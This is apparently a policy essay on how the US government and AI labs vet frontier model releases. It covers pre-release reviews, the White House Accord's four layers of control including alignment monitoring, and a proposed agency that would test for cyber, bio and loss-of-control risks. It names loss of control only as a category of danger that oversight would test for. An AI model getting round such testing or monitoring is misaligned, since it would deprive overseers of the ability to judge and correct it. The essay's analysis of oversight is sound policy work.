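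Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". So the government was publicly approving a model four weeks after it had disclaimed any power to license them.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Under this promise, a jump beyond the best existing models would lead to more outside testing. Anthropic did not define "materially", so it will have to decide, at least at first, which of its models qualify.

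### The August vetting plan

The administration completed its voluntary review process in early August and kept the document private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports its main terms, citing people briefed on White House meetings. The process covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. A developer gives the government a model for 30 days before release. During that time, the developer limits its employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.

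This plan is unusual because it restricts use inside the lab, and its 30-day wait is more than twice as long as the one Anthropic later adopted for capabilities research. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then staff may already have used a model for months, so the restriction would come too late to prevent most of the dangers of internal use.

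The plan covers models based more on their rank than on the size of their gain. The Center for American Progress (2026) describes covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Suppose the best model on the market scores 80 on the 100-point scale used earlier. A lab whose best model improves from 50 to 70 falls outside the plan despite the large jump, while a lab whose best model improves from 80 to 81 may fall inside it. This makes sense if the government mainly wants to know what attackers could newly do, but it is less helpful for finding companies whose models have outgrown their safeguards.

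Companies can't easily work out in advance whether they are covered. The people who briefed Axios said the plan doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the June order lets the government classify the tests and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count.

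How voluntary the process has been since June is also debatable. When a congressman asked what would make the next lab cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A lab therefore risks a letter like the one Anthropic received if it skips the review, yet there are no published criteria for passing it.

### The White House Accord

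On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment
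- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord covers training, so in principle an auditor could find a fault long before a release. But it sets no capability threshold or waiting period, and it doesn't treat a large jump differently. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or require a particular method of testing. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company still decides what to do.

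Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her company sells such assessments and could gain from stricter accreditation. If each lab can choose and pay its own auditor, an auditor who often recommends delays may lose customers. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to labs, or by making it hard for a lab to replace its auditor shortly before a launch. The signatories of the White House AI accord acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

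### Moving the decision out of the lab

Amodei wants an agency that can stop a release, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a set level of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

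In November he expanded his outline for a law to include embedded evaluators, the waiting period and a possible block on training without matching safeguards. The block would let the state act before a dangerous model exists, which neither the August plan nor the accord allows.

The agency would act on how dangerous a model is, whatever the size of the jump, but it could miss some jumps because a compute threshold triggers its tests. A lab that finds a training method three times as efficient can build an equally good model with a third of the computing power. It could therefore make a large gain in capability while staying below a threshold that its previous model had crossed. To catch such models, lawmakers could also require tests for any model that performs as well as one already covered.

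Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Common standards would let outsiders compare one lab's tests with another's, and technical experts can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a standard doesn't stop a launch unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer requires labs to meet it, so the body would complement an agency like Amodei's rather than replace it.

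The June suspension is an argument both for and against such an agency. It showed that the US government will intervene without one, using a law meant for something else. Anthropic objected to how the government acted, but repeated that it wanted the state to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process. With a proper statute, Anthropic could have seen the evidence, answered it and appealed. But the same government would appoint the people who run the agency, so the statute would also have to limit their discretion. Amodei's proposal includes protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

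### Capture, cartels and state power

The largest labs have the most staff to spare for writing standards and advising officials, so the rules could end up favoring them. The August plan has already raised this worry. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the plan's details. Smaller labs complained because they may one day have to meet rules that their competitors helped to shape. However, the plan seems likely to leave out most companies with less advanced models, so for now its burden falls on the large labs. Publishing everything except the dangerous test questions would address most of the complaint.

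Labs that agree with each other to delay releases could break US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. They run less legal risk if they agree on how to test a model and each decides separately when to release it. Existing law reduces the damages that some standards organisations can face, but it doesn't give the participating companies the same protection. If Congress set the timing of releases by statute, the labs would be obeying a law instead of relying on a private agreement.

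A government that controls releases gains power, because it would see the strongest models before the public and could influence which companies get them first. The NSA's role in the August plan makes this a practical concern. The agency helps protect American systems but also uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets, so it could have a reason to keep a model, or a flaw the model has found, from the people who would repair the flaw. A law could give the tests to a civilian body such as CAISI and require any agency that finds flaws to report them. Leaving the decision to the labs also concentrates power, since a few executives then decide who gets the model.

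Foreign competitors and open-weight models are the hardest problem for any national system. The August plan exempts open models, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering adding them. Even if officials add them, they can't make a Chinese lab submit its model or remove copies already downloaded. The investor and White House adviser Marc Andreessen describes a split in the administration between people who want American AI to spread as widely as possible and people who want to hold back the most powerful models. Long delays would help foreign labs win the customers the first group cares about.

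How much a delay would help depends on its length. If closed models stay four to seven months ahead of open-weight models in cybersecurity, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. This could be worthwhile if the review found a serious flaw in the safeguards, and the lab could prepare its launch in the meantime. A six-month hold could use up the whole lead, so an agency would need evidence that foreign labs couldn't soon copy what made the model dangerous, or that defenders were repairing systems fast enough to justify the wait.
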